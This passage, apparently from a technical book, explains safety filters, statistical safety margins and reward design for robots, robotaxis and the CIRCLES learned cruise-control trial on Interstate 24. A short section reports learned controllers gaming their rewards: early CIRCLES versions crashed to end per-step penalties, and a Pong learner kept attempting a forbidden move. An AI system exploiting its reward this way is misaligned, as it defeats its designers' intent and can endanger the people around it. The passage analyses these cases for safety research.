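According to Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, existing barrier-function methods either solve a small optimisation problem at every step, which is slow, or have a neural network learn the barrier, which loses the guarantee.

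### Covering every movement a person could make

Reachability analysis requires only a limit on how fast a person can move, while barrier functions require information about how the person is moving. A reachable set contains every place someone could get to in a given time. Thumm and Althoff's filter encloses each part of the person and each section of the robot arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, that covers everywhere it could be before the arm has stopped. If no arm capsule touches a human one, the arm's movement is safe however the person moves within the speed limit.

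The proof assumes that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from the safety standard ISO 13855. It also assumes that the sensors locate the person within a known error and that the arm follows its planned path exactly.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm whose hand is moving towards them at 1.6 metres per second. The hand can brake at 8 metres per second squared. These figures correspond to the joint limits in Thumm and Althoff's tests for a hand 0.8 metres from the joint. If the system takes 0.05 seconds to respond and may misjudge the person's position by 5 centimetres, the filter adds up:

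| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Hand moves before braking starts | 1.6 × 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Hand moves while braking | 1.6² ÷ (2 × 8) | 0.16 |
| Person moves until the hand stops | 2 × (0.05 + 0.2) | 0.50 |
| Possible measurement error | | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.79 |

The filter must therefore start braking when the person is 0.79 metres away. If the hand moves at half the speed, 0.43 metres is enough. If the person runs at 3 metres per second, the safe distance rises to 1.04 metres, and a filter designed for 2 metres per second could let the moving arm hit them. This risk matters more on a pavement, where children run, than in a workshop.

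Thumm and Althoff trained their arm in simulation beside a recording of a real person who walks to a table and uses a wrench. Without the filter, the arm had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of the 6,000 episodes in a full training run, or roughly 1,200 episodes. With the filter it had none, even though its first 5,000 actions were random. Both versions eventually reached the target about 65 per cent of the time, although the unfiltered arm learned slightly faster.

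In a second test, the person blocked the shortest route. Only the filtered arm learned to go around them. The unfiltered arm hit them in almost every episode during the first half of training. Each collision ended the episode, so preventing collisions also gave the learner more useful experience.

In the first test, about one episode in ten ended when the recorded person walked into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff call this a safe collision, because they guarantee only that the arm will have stopped before anyone touches it. The recorded person could not react to the arm, but the guarantee holds however people react, as long as they stay below the speed limit. It depends much more on the sensors detecting everyone at all times.

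### The price of assuming the worst

A filter that prepares for every possible movement by people nearby can leave a robot hardly able to move on a busy pavement. Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and takes 0.1 seconds to respond. It needs 0.6 seconds and 0.35 metres to stop, and in that time a person could cover 1.2 metres. The robot must therefore brake whenever anyone is within 1.55 metres, even someone walking away.

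Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, measured this price for a robot arm. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and then simulated how much of its planned path an arm with a blunt tool would complete beside them:

| Filter | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stops if anyone is within 1.17 m of its base | 6.8% |
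| Never moves faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stops at the last moment that still prevents contact while moving | 59.2% |
| Permits gentle contact, and assumes every contact could trap someone | 82.3% |
| Permits gentle contact, and checks whether it could trap someone | 92.6% |

These filters reflect options in safety standards. According to Thumm and colleagues, the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2, an international standard for industrial robots, lets a robot work near people if it stops before they can reach it (speed and separation monitoring). The draft also allows contact while the robot is moving if the force, pressure or energy stays below set limits (power and force limiting). A simpler reduced-speed mode treats any contact at less than 0.25 metres per second as safe.

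The contact limits differ by body part. A person who cannot move away, for example because a hand is caught between the arm and a table, can tolerate much less from a sharp tool. Thumm and colleagues combined the draft's values for blunt contact with experimental results for sharp tools. Some of their energy limits, in joules, are:

| Body part | Blunt contact | Sharp edge, person free to move | Sharp edge, person trapped |
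|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

In one of their tests, the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms at the point of contact. At 0.25 metres per second, its kinetic energy (½mv²) would be 0.13 joules. That is above the limit for blunt contact with the face and more than six times the limit for a sharp edge against a trapped hand. Thumm and colleagues also argue that the reduced-speed mode does not guarantee safety for heavy robots or sharp tools.

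They also tested their filter on a real arm while a person worked beside it. With this filter, the arm completed 93.7 per cent of its path, compared with 55.9 per cent with a filter that allows no contact while the arm is moving. To check that contact would be gentle enough, they had the arm hit a force gauge and a pendulum instead of people, and no measurement exceeded the limits.

This is direct evidence that a filtered arm can work efficiently beside a real person, but that arm followed a fixed routine, so it did not expose the person to exploratory actions. Thumm and Althoff's arm learned by trial and error, but only beside a recording of a person.

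The contact limits also suit bystanders less well than workers. Thumm and colleagues assume that people do not actively move into a painful contact. They use animal dewclaws in place of human skin for some of the sharp-tool limits, and their limits do not vary with age. A factory can train its workers, who may accept an occasional bump as part of the job, but a toddler on a pavement has had no training and has not agreed to be bumped, even gently.

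### Sizing a margin from past mistakes

Another way to avoid freezing is to forecast where people will go and leave a margin for error. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets this margin from earlier forecasting errors. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, give the basic rule. Collect n past errors, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the error in position q as the margin, where α is the acceptable chance of a miss:

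$$q=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and an α of 0.1, q is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 metres, the robot keeps an extra 0.4 metres from each forecast position. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within the margin. The proof requires no assumption about the distribution of the errors or the quality of the forecast, though a poor forecast gives a wide margin.

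The 90 per cent applies to one person at one moment. If ten people's errors were independent, all ten would be within their margins only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A designer can avoid this by combining everyone's errors into a single number before setting the margin, but the robot then needs more room.

Exploration breaks the assumption that future errors will resemble past ones. Huang and colleagues point out that a new robot plan changes how people move, so the old margins are no longer guaranteed to hold. They simulate people's reactions to the proposed plan, set new margins from the errors, make a new plan and repeat. This works to the extent that simulated pedestrians react like real ones. In their simulator, each person efficiently avoids everyone else, so it doesn't represent a crowd in which many people are looking at their phones.

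Another remedy is for the robot to adjust its margin as it operates, for example by shrinking it by 1 centimetre after each error that falls inside it and widening it by 9 centimetres after each error that falls outside. The margin then settles where about one error in ten falls outside. Like the Lagrange multiplier, this method protects people on average over a long period, and it widens the margin only after someone has moved in a way the robot did not allow for.

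*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines an adjustable margin of this kind with a filter. The robot plans a route that may enter the margins at a penalty, then checks the route against them. If the route fails, the robot tries a few slower or turning manoeuvres, and finally braking. When even braking fails the check because someone is already too close, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

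The paper proves a limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone. The limit is the sum of the target miss rate, the share of steps in which the sensors missed a person, the share with no certified action, and a term that shrinks with time. If the first three are 5, 1 and 2 per cent, the robot may be too close in up to 8 per cent of steps, plus the last term. That term is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so it falls by only about half between a thousand steps and a million. The guarantee is therefore weak early on, when a learner is likely to be least predictable.

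In simulated crowds of 4 to 12 people, CoCoNav reached its goal in 80 to 100 per cent of runs and collided in at most 10 per cent. Each setting had only ten runs, so one collision counts as 10 per cent. Facing a stream of eight people, a rival method that treated its margins as strict limits took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never reached the goal within the time limit. A planner that reacted only to people's current positions collided in every run of that setting. The researchers also ran CoCoNav on a real four-legged robot but did not report a collision rate.

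*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar margins to train a learner. The cost measures how far the robot enters the margins, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps this cost near a limit. The learner therefore gets feedback before it hits anyone, which helps when collisions are rare. After training, it collided in 2.9 per cent of runs across a simulated area with 20 people, compared with 7.3 per cent for a version with no margins or constraint.

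When a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 metres per second, these rates rose to 12.8 and 25.8 per cent. The margins reduced the harm from unfamiliar behaviour but did not prevent it, and the results exclude collisions during training. Yao and colleagues then tested the trained robot outdoors among real people and reported safe behaviour in sparse and dense crowds. The robot did no further learning there, so these people encountered a finished policy.

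### Several robots, several filters

Other robots add a further difficulty, because they may be exploring too. Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh (2020), in *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, separate the risk that a place poses to the learner itself from the risk that arises when two robots are in the same place. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses measurements from some places to estimate values elsewhere, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. The learner may move to place s only if:

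$$\mu(s)-\beta\,\sigma(s)\ge h \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{low}}(\text{no joint danger})\ge c$$

The first condition is that a place's cautious safety estimate, μ − βσ, must be at least h. Here μ is the estimated safety score, σ is its uncertainty, β sets how cautious the learner is, and h is the lowest acceptable score (not a barrier function). If μ is 1, β is 2 and h is −0.5, a place with σ of 0.4 meets this condition because its cautious estimate is 0.2. The learner must avoid a place with σ of 0.8, because its cautious estimate is −0.6. The learner must also be likely enough to get back to places it already knows are safe.

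For the second condition, the learner watches the other robots, estimates how much each explores, and calculates a pessimistic probability that their next moves will avoid a dangerous combination. This probability must be at least c.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated patch of Mars with 19 other rovers that explored at random and did not try to avoid collisions. Their learner was much safer than one that considered only the terrain, but discovered slightly fewer new places. They set c to 0.7, so the learner could accept an estimated risk of up to 30 per cent at each step. If the risk were 30 per cent at every step, the learner would have only a 3 per cent chance of completing ten steps safely (0.7¹⁰), although the pessimistic estimate is probably too high.

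The method looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a collision that becomes unavoidable two steps later. It also assumes all agents have the same reward, which helps the learner predict what the others will do. A shared reward is plausible for rovers on one mission but not for bystanders.

When every robot has its own filter, the filters can conflict. In the method of Guo, Zhao and colleagues, two approaching robots keep a margin that assumes both will brake. If each travels at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, each needs half a metre to stop, so the margin is 1 metre, ignoring a small constant. If the second robot belongs to another company and does not brake, they will collide at about 1.4 metres per second, even though the first brakes as hard as it can.

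Filters that don't rely on help from other robots avoid this problem but may cause a deadlock. When two robots meet in a doorway, each filter blocks its robot from going forward. Staying in place is safe for both, so neither filter makes its robot back away. If the robots do back away from each other, one may reverse towards a pedestrian and run out of safe actions. Guo and colleagues handle such cases by training a shared planner that coordinates the robots at a level above their individual filters. Robots from rival companies would need an agreed rule for which one gives way, or a common way of dividing responsibility, like the shares that researchers have learned from traffic.

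### What a filter lets through

A filter protects people only from the harms its designers defined. Most of these filters define harm as contact, or as coming closer than a set distance. A delivery robot that drives straight at a man and stops 50 centimetres from his shins satisfies a half-metre rule, but he may well find this frightening, especially if he cannot step aside quickly. Yao and colleagues partly address this by adding a comfort distance around each person to their cost function, but the designer chooses one distance for everyone. Speed, direction and surprise probably matter too.

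Stopping, the standard fallback, can injure people as well as block their way. A blind pedestrian might walk into the stationary robot, and Thumm and Althoff's definition would count that collision as safe. A better fallback for a pavement robot might be to pull over where people can get past, if it can reach such a place safely.

A robot can avoid collisions and still get in people's way. Yao and colleagues also measured how much of the time their robot intruded on the paths that people were about to take. An older rule-based method intruded least, at 1.1 per cent of the time, but collided in 27.5 per cent of runs. Their method intruded 2.7 per cent of the time and collided far less often. An operator would have to report both measures to show this trade-off, since intrusions alone would make the more dangerous robot look better.

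All of these tests measured lost time for the operator. Thumm and colleagues recorded how much of its path the arm completed, and CoCoNav's results include how long the robot took to cross the crowd. Neither recorded how long people waited for the robot or how far they walked around it, so a robot can look more efficient because pedestrians have learned to get out of its way.

The people in these experiments also differ from those who meet a robot by chance. Thumm and colleagues recorded the movements of six volunteers who knew why they were there, and simulated pedestrians cannot report how they feel. The runner in Chicago who found delivery robots blocking her way had no such preparation. To find out how a robot's exploration affects someone like her, researchers would have to observe passers-by as well as the robot, and ask them whether they felt safe.

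## Driving: learning in simulation, then sharing the road

A car can't learn on a public road the way the delivery robot learns on its pavement. If it made one decision a second and chose at random 5 per cent of the time, it would act randomly about every 20 seconds, at speed and in traffic. Developers therefore do nearly all the trial and error off public roads. The cars they put on the road run a fixed policy that changes only when developers install an update.

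In November 2022, a research project called CIRCLES ran learned cruise controllers on about 100 cars during the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. A person steered each car, while the controller set its cruising speed and its distance from the car in front. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the controllers learned, and *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger system.

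The project was meant to help other drivers. In dense traffic, one driver brakes a little too hard, the next brakes harder, and half a mile back somebody stops for no visible reason. These stop-and-go waves waste fuel. A car that keeps a larger gap can slow down gently instead of stopping, which gives the drivers behind it less to react to. Those drivers are bystanders who gain if the controller works, but may lose time or have to brake suddenly if it doesn't.

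### From recordings to the road

The engineers started with recordings of people driving an instrumented car on 14.5 kilometres of the interstate. The car logged its speed and the gap ahead of it, and 60 of these drives, 8.8 hours in all, became the main training data. In the simulator, a lead car replays one recording. The learner follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the learner in a single lane. The program runs 2,000 steps a second, so if each step represents a tenth of a second, it simulates an hour of driving in 18 seconds.

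Engineers can test a controller on a closed road among real drivers who know about the test. In a 2016 experiment by some of the same researchers, people drove 21 cars around a circular road, and traffic waves formed without any obstacle. When one car switched to a hand-written controller, the variation in speed fell by 50 to 80 per cent and fuel use by 20 to 40 per cent.

CIRCLES then tried learned controllers on four cars on Interstate 24. Later, engineers took the new version on test drives with a laptop connected and found numerous bugs. They stopped making substantial changes shortly before the main test. They compared 12 vehicle controllers in simulation, each with two versions of a "speed planner", a central program that suggests a target speed to each car based on the traffic ahead. The neural network that went on the road was therefore already finished.

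### Simulated drivers who never look at their phones

This sequence protects bystanders only if the simulated people behave enough like real ones. The 24 drivers behind the learner follow a standard formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, which gives each driver's acceleration:

$$1.3\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{35}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^*=2+\max\!\left(0,\;1.24\,v+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{1.3\times 2}}\right)$$

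Here v is the driver's speed in metres per second, s is the gap to the car ahead, s* is the gap the driver wants, and Δv is how fast the gap is closing. A driver travelling at 20 metres per second behind a car at the same speed wants a gap of 26.8 metres. If the gap is 20 metres, the driver brakes at about 1.2 m/s², and if it is 40 metres, the driver accelerates at about 0.6 m/s².

Drivers of this kind were used because they produce realistic waves. But they always see the car ahead and respond at once, and the simulator has additional safeguards to stop them from colliding. If the learner brakes suddenly in front of a real driver who is reading a message, that driver may hit it from behind. In the simulator, the same mistake only slightly increases fuel use. The simulator can measure how much extra fuel the learner makes the drivers behind it use, but it is a poor guide to how often the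 learner would injure them.

A single-lane simulation also leaves out drivers who overtake or cut into the large gap the learner opens. The CIRCLES team added a lane-changing model based on data to check that the controllers could cope. In *Cooperative Cruising*, Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues (2024) simulated several lanes on a two-kilometre stretch of the same interstate. They had no highway data for calibrating how boldly people change lanes, so they adjusted this by eye until it looked realistic. This setting matters a good deal, because drivers who squeezed into small gaps slowed traffic, and timid drivers disrupted it too. Veksler and colleagues recommend using real data where it exists.

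They also corrected a measurement that left some bystanders out altogether. A simulated road has a beginning, and a controller that holds up traffic there can stop new cars from entering. The cars already on the road then go faster, so the average speed improves, although a queue has formed just outside the simulation. Veksler and colleagues count a waiting car as travelling at zero:

$$\bar v=\frac{\text{distance driven}}{\text{time of leaving}-\text{time the car was due to enter}}$$

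A car that covers two kilometres in 100 seconds averages 20 metres per second. If it first waited 100 seconds to enter, counting the wait lowers its average to 10 metres per second, so the controller gets no benefit from having kept it out.

Simulated people can also react too much, unlike the recorded road users in Li and Okhrin's tests, who apparently could not react to the car at all. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, predict reactions in layers. The lowest layer predicts what will happen next from the current situation and the learner's action. The next layer uses that prediction to make a new one that accounts for how the vehicles affect one another. If the learner edges out of a side street, for example, the lowest layer might predict that an approaching van will keep its speed, and the next that it will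 brake.

This is more realistic, but it could teach the learner that vans brake when it edges out. Its collision penalty would stay low because other drivers would do most of the avoiding. To prevent this, a designer would have to add a penalty for making other people brake.

In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework for Safe and Robust Driving*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) address situations that the simulator rarely or never produced. They warn that learned policies may struggle at junctions without traffic lights. Their learner, which they trained and tested in simulation, compares actions by the average of their worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. For example, waiting at a junction might always score 5 points, while going scores 10 points 99 times in 100 and −100 the other time. Going has the better average (8.9), but its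 worst 5 per cent of outcomes average −12, so a learner using this measure would wait.

The method also trains several networks on different parts of the data. When they disagree about an action, a safety filter applies stricter limits, so the car becomes more cautious in unfamiliar situations. But the "worst outcomes" are those with the lowest reward for the learner, so frightening a cyclist makes an outcome worse only if the designer has included cyclists' fear in the reward.

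### Whose fuel the reward counted

The CIRCLES controller went through five main versions, and the results changed sharply when the reward began to include other people's fuel.

| Version | Main change to the reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalises the car's own fuel use and its hard acceleration and braking | Cars crash and leave very large gaps |
| 2 | Adds 1 point per step and a penalty for gaps that are too small or too large | Crashes continue; most controllers worsen fuel economy; where the car itself saves fuel, traffic as a whole does not |
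| 3 | Replaces the car's own fuel with the average for the car and the 24 drivers behind it | No crashes; fuel economy rises 20% for the whole group and 27% for the car |
| 4 | Adds a small penalty for large gaps | Reasonable gaps; gains of 23% and 27% |
| 5 (used on the road) | Adds a penalty for departing from the planner's target speed | Reasonable gaps; a gain of 23% for the whole group |

According to Jang and colleagues, the cars in version 1 crashed to avoid penalties. Every step in that version brought a loss, and a crash presumably ended the losses. If a car lost half a point per step, it would lose 500 points over 1,000 steps, but only 50 if it crashed at step 100. Version 2 gave the learner a point for every step, which made it worthwhile to keep driving, but that alone did not stop the crashes.

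Version 3 is weaker evidence than it looks for putting other people's interests in the reward, because it also made other changes. The learner could see how the speed of the car ahead had been changing, and it considered a longer period when choosing its actions. Either change could help it anticipate a wave and avoid a crash. Without a version that changed only the fuel term, it is impossible to tell how much of the 20 per cent came from including the other drivers' interests.

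In version 3, the learner's own fuel use made up only one twenty-fifth of the fuel term, yet the car still saved more fuel than the group did. Driving smoothly saves fuel for everyone, so the interests of the operator and the bystanders nearly matched on fuel, and a welfare term is easy to accept when they do.

### The braking override

In simulation, the first four versions controlled the car's acceleration directly, and from version 2 the learner could see the gaps at which an override would take over. The override estimates the time to a collision, exaggerating the learner's speed to be cautious:

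$$\text{time}=\frac{\text{gap}}{v\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)+1-v_{\text{ahead}}}$$

If the result is 6 seconds or less, the car brakes at 3 m/s² whatever the learner has chosen. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. A calculation using their true speeds wouldn't trigger the override even if they were one metre apart, because the gap isn't closing. The exaggerated speed makes the denominator 5 (34 + 1 − 30), so the override brakes whenever the gap is 30 metres or less.

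A gap of 30 metres is one second of driving at that speed, which is sensible in normal traffic but doesn't guarantee safety. If the car ahead braked at 8 m/s², it would stop in about 56 metres. The learner, braking at 3 m/s², would need 150 metres but have only 86, the 30-metre gap plus the 56 metres the car ahead travels while stopping. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require a much larger gap for a car that brakes so gently. Jang and colleagues describe the override as a soft constraint and used it to improve training. The cars on the road relied on the manufacturer's own systems.

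A second override made the car accelerate if the gap grew beyond 120 metres, or beyond 6 seconds of driving if that was longer. Without such a limit, the car could save the most fuel by stopping. The drivers behind would stop too, and the resulting traffic jam would score well on an objective that counted only fuel. The reward also penalised the learner when the gap reached either override's limit, to discourage it from relying on the overrides. The Pong learner that kept attempting a forbidden move shows why such a penalty is worth trying, but also that it may not be enough.

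### The time of the drivers behind

Version 5 combined two learned controllers, because one of them saved fuel at a price that no driver would accept. The engineers tested both in three kinds of simulated traffic, with learned controllers on 4 per cent of the cars. These are the results with one of the two speed planners:

| Simulated traffic | Controller | Fuel saved per mile | Change in average speed |
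|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Low-speed | 6.7% | +8.7% |
| | High-speed | 0.9% | +3.2% |
| Stop-and-go waves | Low-speed | 18.5% | −1.7% |
| | High-speed | −1.4% | +0.2% |
| Free-flowing | Low-speed | 25.1% | −27.5% |
| | High-speed | 0.0% | +0.3% |

In free-flowing traffic, the low-speed controller improved fuel economy from 36.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon but cut the average speed from 71.9 to 52.1 mph. On a 7.2-mile journey, each driver would save about 0.05 gallons and lose about 2.3 minutes. At $3.50 a gallon, the saving would be 17 cents, which is worth the delay only to someone who values their time at less than about $4.50 an hour. The other speed planner reduced the average speed even more, by 34 per cent.

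The reward had no term for other drivers' time. It penalised the car for departing from the planner's target speed, but evidently this did not keep traffic at its normal pace. Lee and colleagues had decided that a controller for free-flowing traffic should not reduce fuel economy, speed or the number of cars getting through. The engineers therefore used the low-speed controller below 60 mph and the high-speed controller above it. In free-flowing traffic, the combination neither saved fuel nor delayed anyone.

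So a rule outside the reward gave some protection to a bystander interest that the reward left out. This worked because the team measured average speed when comparing the controllers, and the loss of speed was too large to miss. The team could not have caught a harm that none of its three measures recorded, such as more people braking hard or changing lanes. Like a pooled cost limit, an average speed would also hide a loss that fell on a few drivers.

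### A hundred cars in ordinary traffic

In most of the test cars, the team's computer could not control acceleration directly, so it operated the cruise control by imitating presses of the steering wheel buttons. The learned controller could set a top speed and a following distance of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. It received a signal showing whether there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, but not the distance to that car. The cruise control kept the gap using its own sensors.

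The speed setting also had to stay between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. At 45 mph, for example, the controller could choose any setting from 30 to 50 mph. This arrangement, a safety filter, protected the driver ahead even if the neural network produced nonsense. It gave less protection to the driver behind, who had to respond if a lower setting made the car slow down.

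The team added the limits around the current speed because the people in its own cars wanted a smoother ride. Of 702 people who responded to an announcement, 170 attended a training session and became test drivers, who could say when a manoeuvre felt wrong. The other drivers on the interstate had no such influence on the design, and a later section discusses whether the team should have asked them.

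Although the network itself had stopped learning, the engineers were still experimenting during the test week:

- **Monday:** five cars tried the learned controller while more than 80 used ordinary cruise control. The speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car was at a full stop, and the speed planner sent only default values.
- **Tuesday:** bad weather kept the main fleet off the road, and eight cars tried a corrected version.
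- **Wednesday:** more than 80 cars ran the controller. The software mistook some eastbound locations for westbound ones, and the planner's server was offline for about ten minutes.
- **Thursday:** the server responded slowly or not at all. Ten cars tried a further correction while the main fleet ran with the server fault.
- **Friday:** 100 cars ran the corrected version.

Trying each change on a few cars first meant that far fewer people were near a car with a new fault. Monday's 59 mph error affected five cars instead of 80. But a gradual release can't catch everything, and Thursday's server fault reached the main fleet. Lee and colleagues see the ability to choose the next controller using results less than 24 hours old as a strength of their design. Choosing controllers this way is also a form of exploration, because engineers pick the next action overnight and collect part of their data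 from the surrounding traffic.

### What the cameras recorded

A row of 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the interstate recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Jang and colleagues still could not measure how much fuel the experiment saved, because nobody knows what the traffic would have done without it, and traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison. Instead, they compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest test car. If the test cars calm the traffic, vehicles close behind them should drive more steadily than vehicles farther back.

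Speeds varied less close behind a test car, and vehicles there burned less fuel at any given moment. The researchers also measured the combined spread of speeds and accelerations in the slower traffic during part of Friday morning. The spread was about 29 per cent smaller for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a test car (10.23) than for those between 300 and 600 metres behind (14.40).

The fuel result is weaker than it sounds because vehicles close behind a test car were also slower on average, and slower vehicles usually burn less fuel per second. If one car travels at 20 metres per second and burns 1 gram of fuel a second, and another travels at 25 and burns 1.25, the slower car uses 20 per cent less fuel each second, but both burn 0.05 grams per metre. A driver's fuel cost depends on the total burned over the journey, so a lower rate per second doesn't show that anyone saved money.

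The test cars drove in assigned lanes and started together from one base rather than being spread at random through the traffic, so the vehicles just behind them may have differed in other ways from vehicles farther back. Speeds clustered less on Friday, with the full fleet, than on Tuesday, without it, but Tuesday had bad weather, which may explain some of the difference. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them.

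The project's public summary, Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page, makes a stronger claim. It states that the experiment demonstrated lower fuel use for all vehicles, with test cars making up about 5 per cent of traffic. The US Department of Energy's record of the final report, *CIRCLES*, estimates the test cars' local share at more than 2 per cent. Neither source gives a measured saving. Jang and colleagues' best-supported figure for the controller they used is a gain of about 9 per cent in simulated congested traffic.

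Later research on the same road has not supplied the missing figure. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) derives more than 500,000 simulated journeys from nine weeks of camera data. Its sample of waves is much larger, but it comes from ordinary traffic in 2024, and the study examines what smoothing could achieve.

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes another project, which used a learned system to set speed limits on Interstate 24. A speed limit applies openly to everyone on that stretch of road, whereas a driver stuck behind a test car can't know that a program chose the car's speed, or why.

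### Altruistic driving

Researchers who study "altruistic" cars ask how much a car should give up for other people on the road. A common way to write the balance, borrowed from psychology, uses an angle φ called social value orientation:

$$r=\cos\varphi\; r_{\text{own}}+\sin\varphi\; r_{\text{others}}$$

At 0 degrees only the car's own interests count, at 45 degrees both sides count equally, and at 90 degrees only the interests of others count. Suppose letting somebody merge delays the car by 2 seconds and saves the drivers behind a total of 10 seconds. The car gives way if 10 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, which is true when φ is above about 11 degrees. As in the example with two agents and one key, a small weight on the interests of others is enough when the benefit to them is large.

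Several learners can smooth traffic together without much altruism. Jang and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of a California freeway in which one car in ten learned to save energy. Each learner saw only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Average fuel use across all vehicles fell by 25 per cent, and just as many cars got through. In that setting, too, the same behaviour benefited the learners and the other drivers.

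Interests conflict when a car's passengers may arrive later so that other people can arrive sooner. Veksler and colleagues assume that automated cars are altruistic and share the goal of reducing congestion, and suggest that incentives could encourage this. In their system, a central program tells automated cars near a junction to leave larger gaps, so that others can merge without making the traffic behind them brake. The program can lengthen a car's normal gap but not shorten it, which protects the driver in front from a bad command.

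A manufacturer that sold an altruistic car might lose customers to one that sold a selfish car. If most cars were altruistic, a selfish one would do especially well, because the others would keep making room for it. Someone would have to pay drivers for the lost time or require every manufacturer to use a similar weight. Otherwise competition for customers will probably determine the angle φ, and car buyers will have more influence on it than pedestrians.

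The simulations also leave out pedestrians and cyclists, the people who are most exposed, because they model an interstate. The harms in these studies are wasted fuel and lost time. A car that makes room for merging drivers might still pass a cyclist too closely, because the reward counts only the vehicles whose speed the program records as "others".

### What crash records reveal about exploration

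Crash records from driverless taxis, which share streets with pedestrians and cyclists, are the most direct evidence of harm to people outside the car. But they provide little evidence about exploration, because a deployed driving policy is mostly fixed between updates and a crash rate measures how the finished policy behaves. The rate excludes training in simulation, where nobody was at risk, and may not separate out the supervised drives in which a new version was first tested in real traffic.

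After the Waymo collision in Santa Monica, federal investigators asked whether the car had been cautious enough for the place and time of day. Their question concerned the driving policy Waymo had chosen to release, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the car was experimenting.

Every update creates a new policy, however, and a new policy is hard to judge because injuries are rare. Suppose human drivers injure a pedestrian once in 2 million miles on the same streets. A new version that was exactly as dangerous would have about a 5 per cent chance of driving 6 million miles without injuring anyone. The operator would therefore need roughly 6 million miles without an injury to have good evidence that the version was safer than a human. A fleet that drives a million miles a week needs six weeks to cover that distance, so if the operator installs an update every month, no version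 will have a long enough record of its own.

The usual solution is to combine the records of many versions, which can hide a bad one. Suppose ten versions each drive 4 million miles. Nine of them injure one pedestrian each, and the tenth injures five. Together they injure 14 people in 40 million miles, or one per 2.9 million miles or so, which is better than the human rate. But the tenth version injures one person every 800,000 miles, two and a half times the human rate. Most of the harm done in finding out that this version was worse fell on the people who encountered it.

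Crash records also leave out minor harms. They don't normally include a cyclist who swerves to avoid a driverless car and stays upright, or a pedestrian who waits at a crossing because she can't tell whether the car has detected her. To learn how software updates affect bystanders, a regulator would need the number of injuries and near misses for each version, along with its release date and the miles it had driven. The regulator would also need separate figures for supervised testing, where a new policy is most likely to surprise the people around it.

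## Online platforms: who pays for exploration

A news site or a video app can try something new on every visitor. Researchers call the problem of choosing what to try the bandit problem, after slot machines, which gamblers nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must decide which lever to pull next. Similarly, a news site shows a reader one of several headlines, records whether she clicks, and picks a headline for the next reader. This problem is simpler than the delivery robot's because an action doesn't change the situation that follows, so the next reader arrives whichever headline the last one saw.

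Suppose 6 per cent of readers click on headline A and 5 per cent on headline B. The site has to show B to some readers to learn that it is worse. If it shows B to 10,000 readers, it gets about 100 fewer clicks than if it had shown them A. This loss is called regret. Those readers get a less interesting page so that later readers can get a better one.

Exploration can also harm other people. A group of users may get worse service because the site has learned mostly from a different group. People who never open the page can also be affected, such as a journalist whose article lost its place to headline B, a seller whose goods dropped to the second page of results, or a friend who receives an invitation that the site is testing. Only these outsiders are bystanders in the full sense, because users chose the service and usually benefit from what it learns (a later section discusses consent). Most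 of the theory is about users, but the field experiments also provide some evidence about outsiders.

### More users, worse directions

More data about other people can make a platform serve someone worse. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) show this in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, with an app that gives driving directions across two bridges. Everyone is going to the same place. The majority, 95 per cent of users, can reach only the top bridge. Among the other 5 per cent, the minority, 95 per cent can reach only the bottom bridge and the rest can use either. The app has a choice of bridge for only one user in 400 (0.05 × 0.05).

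The app uses LinUCB, a standard algorithm that favours options it knows little about. In this example, it gives each bridge a score and sends anyone with a choice over the bridge with the higher one:

$$\text{score}=\text{average result so far}+\frac{f}{\sqrt{n}}$$

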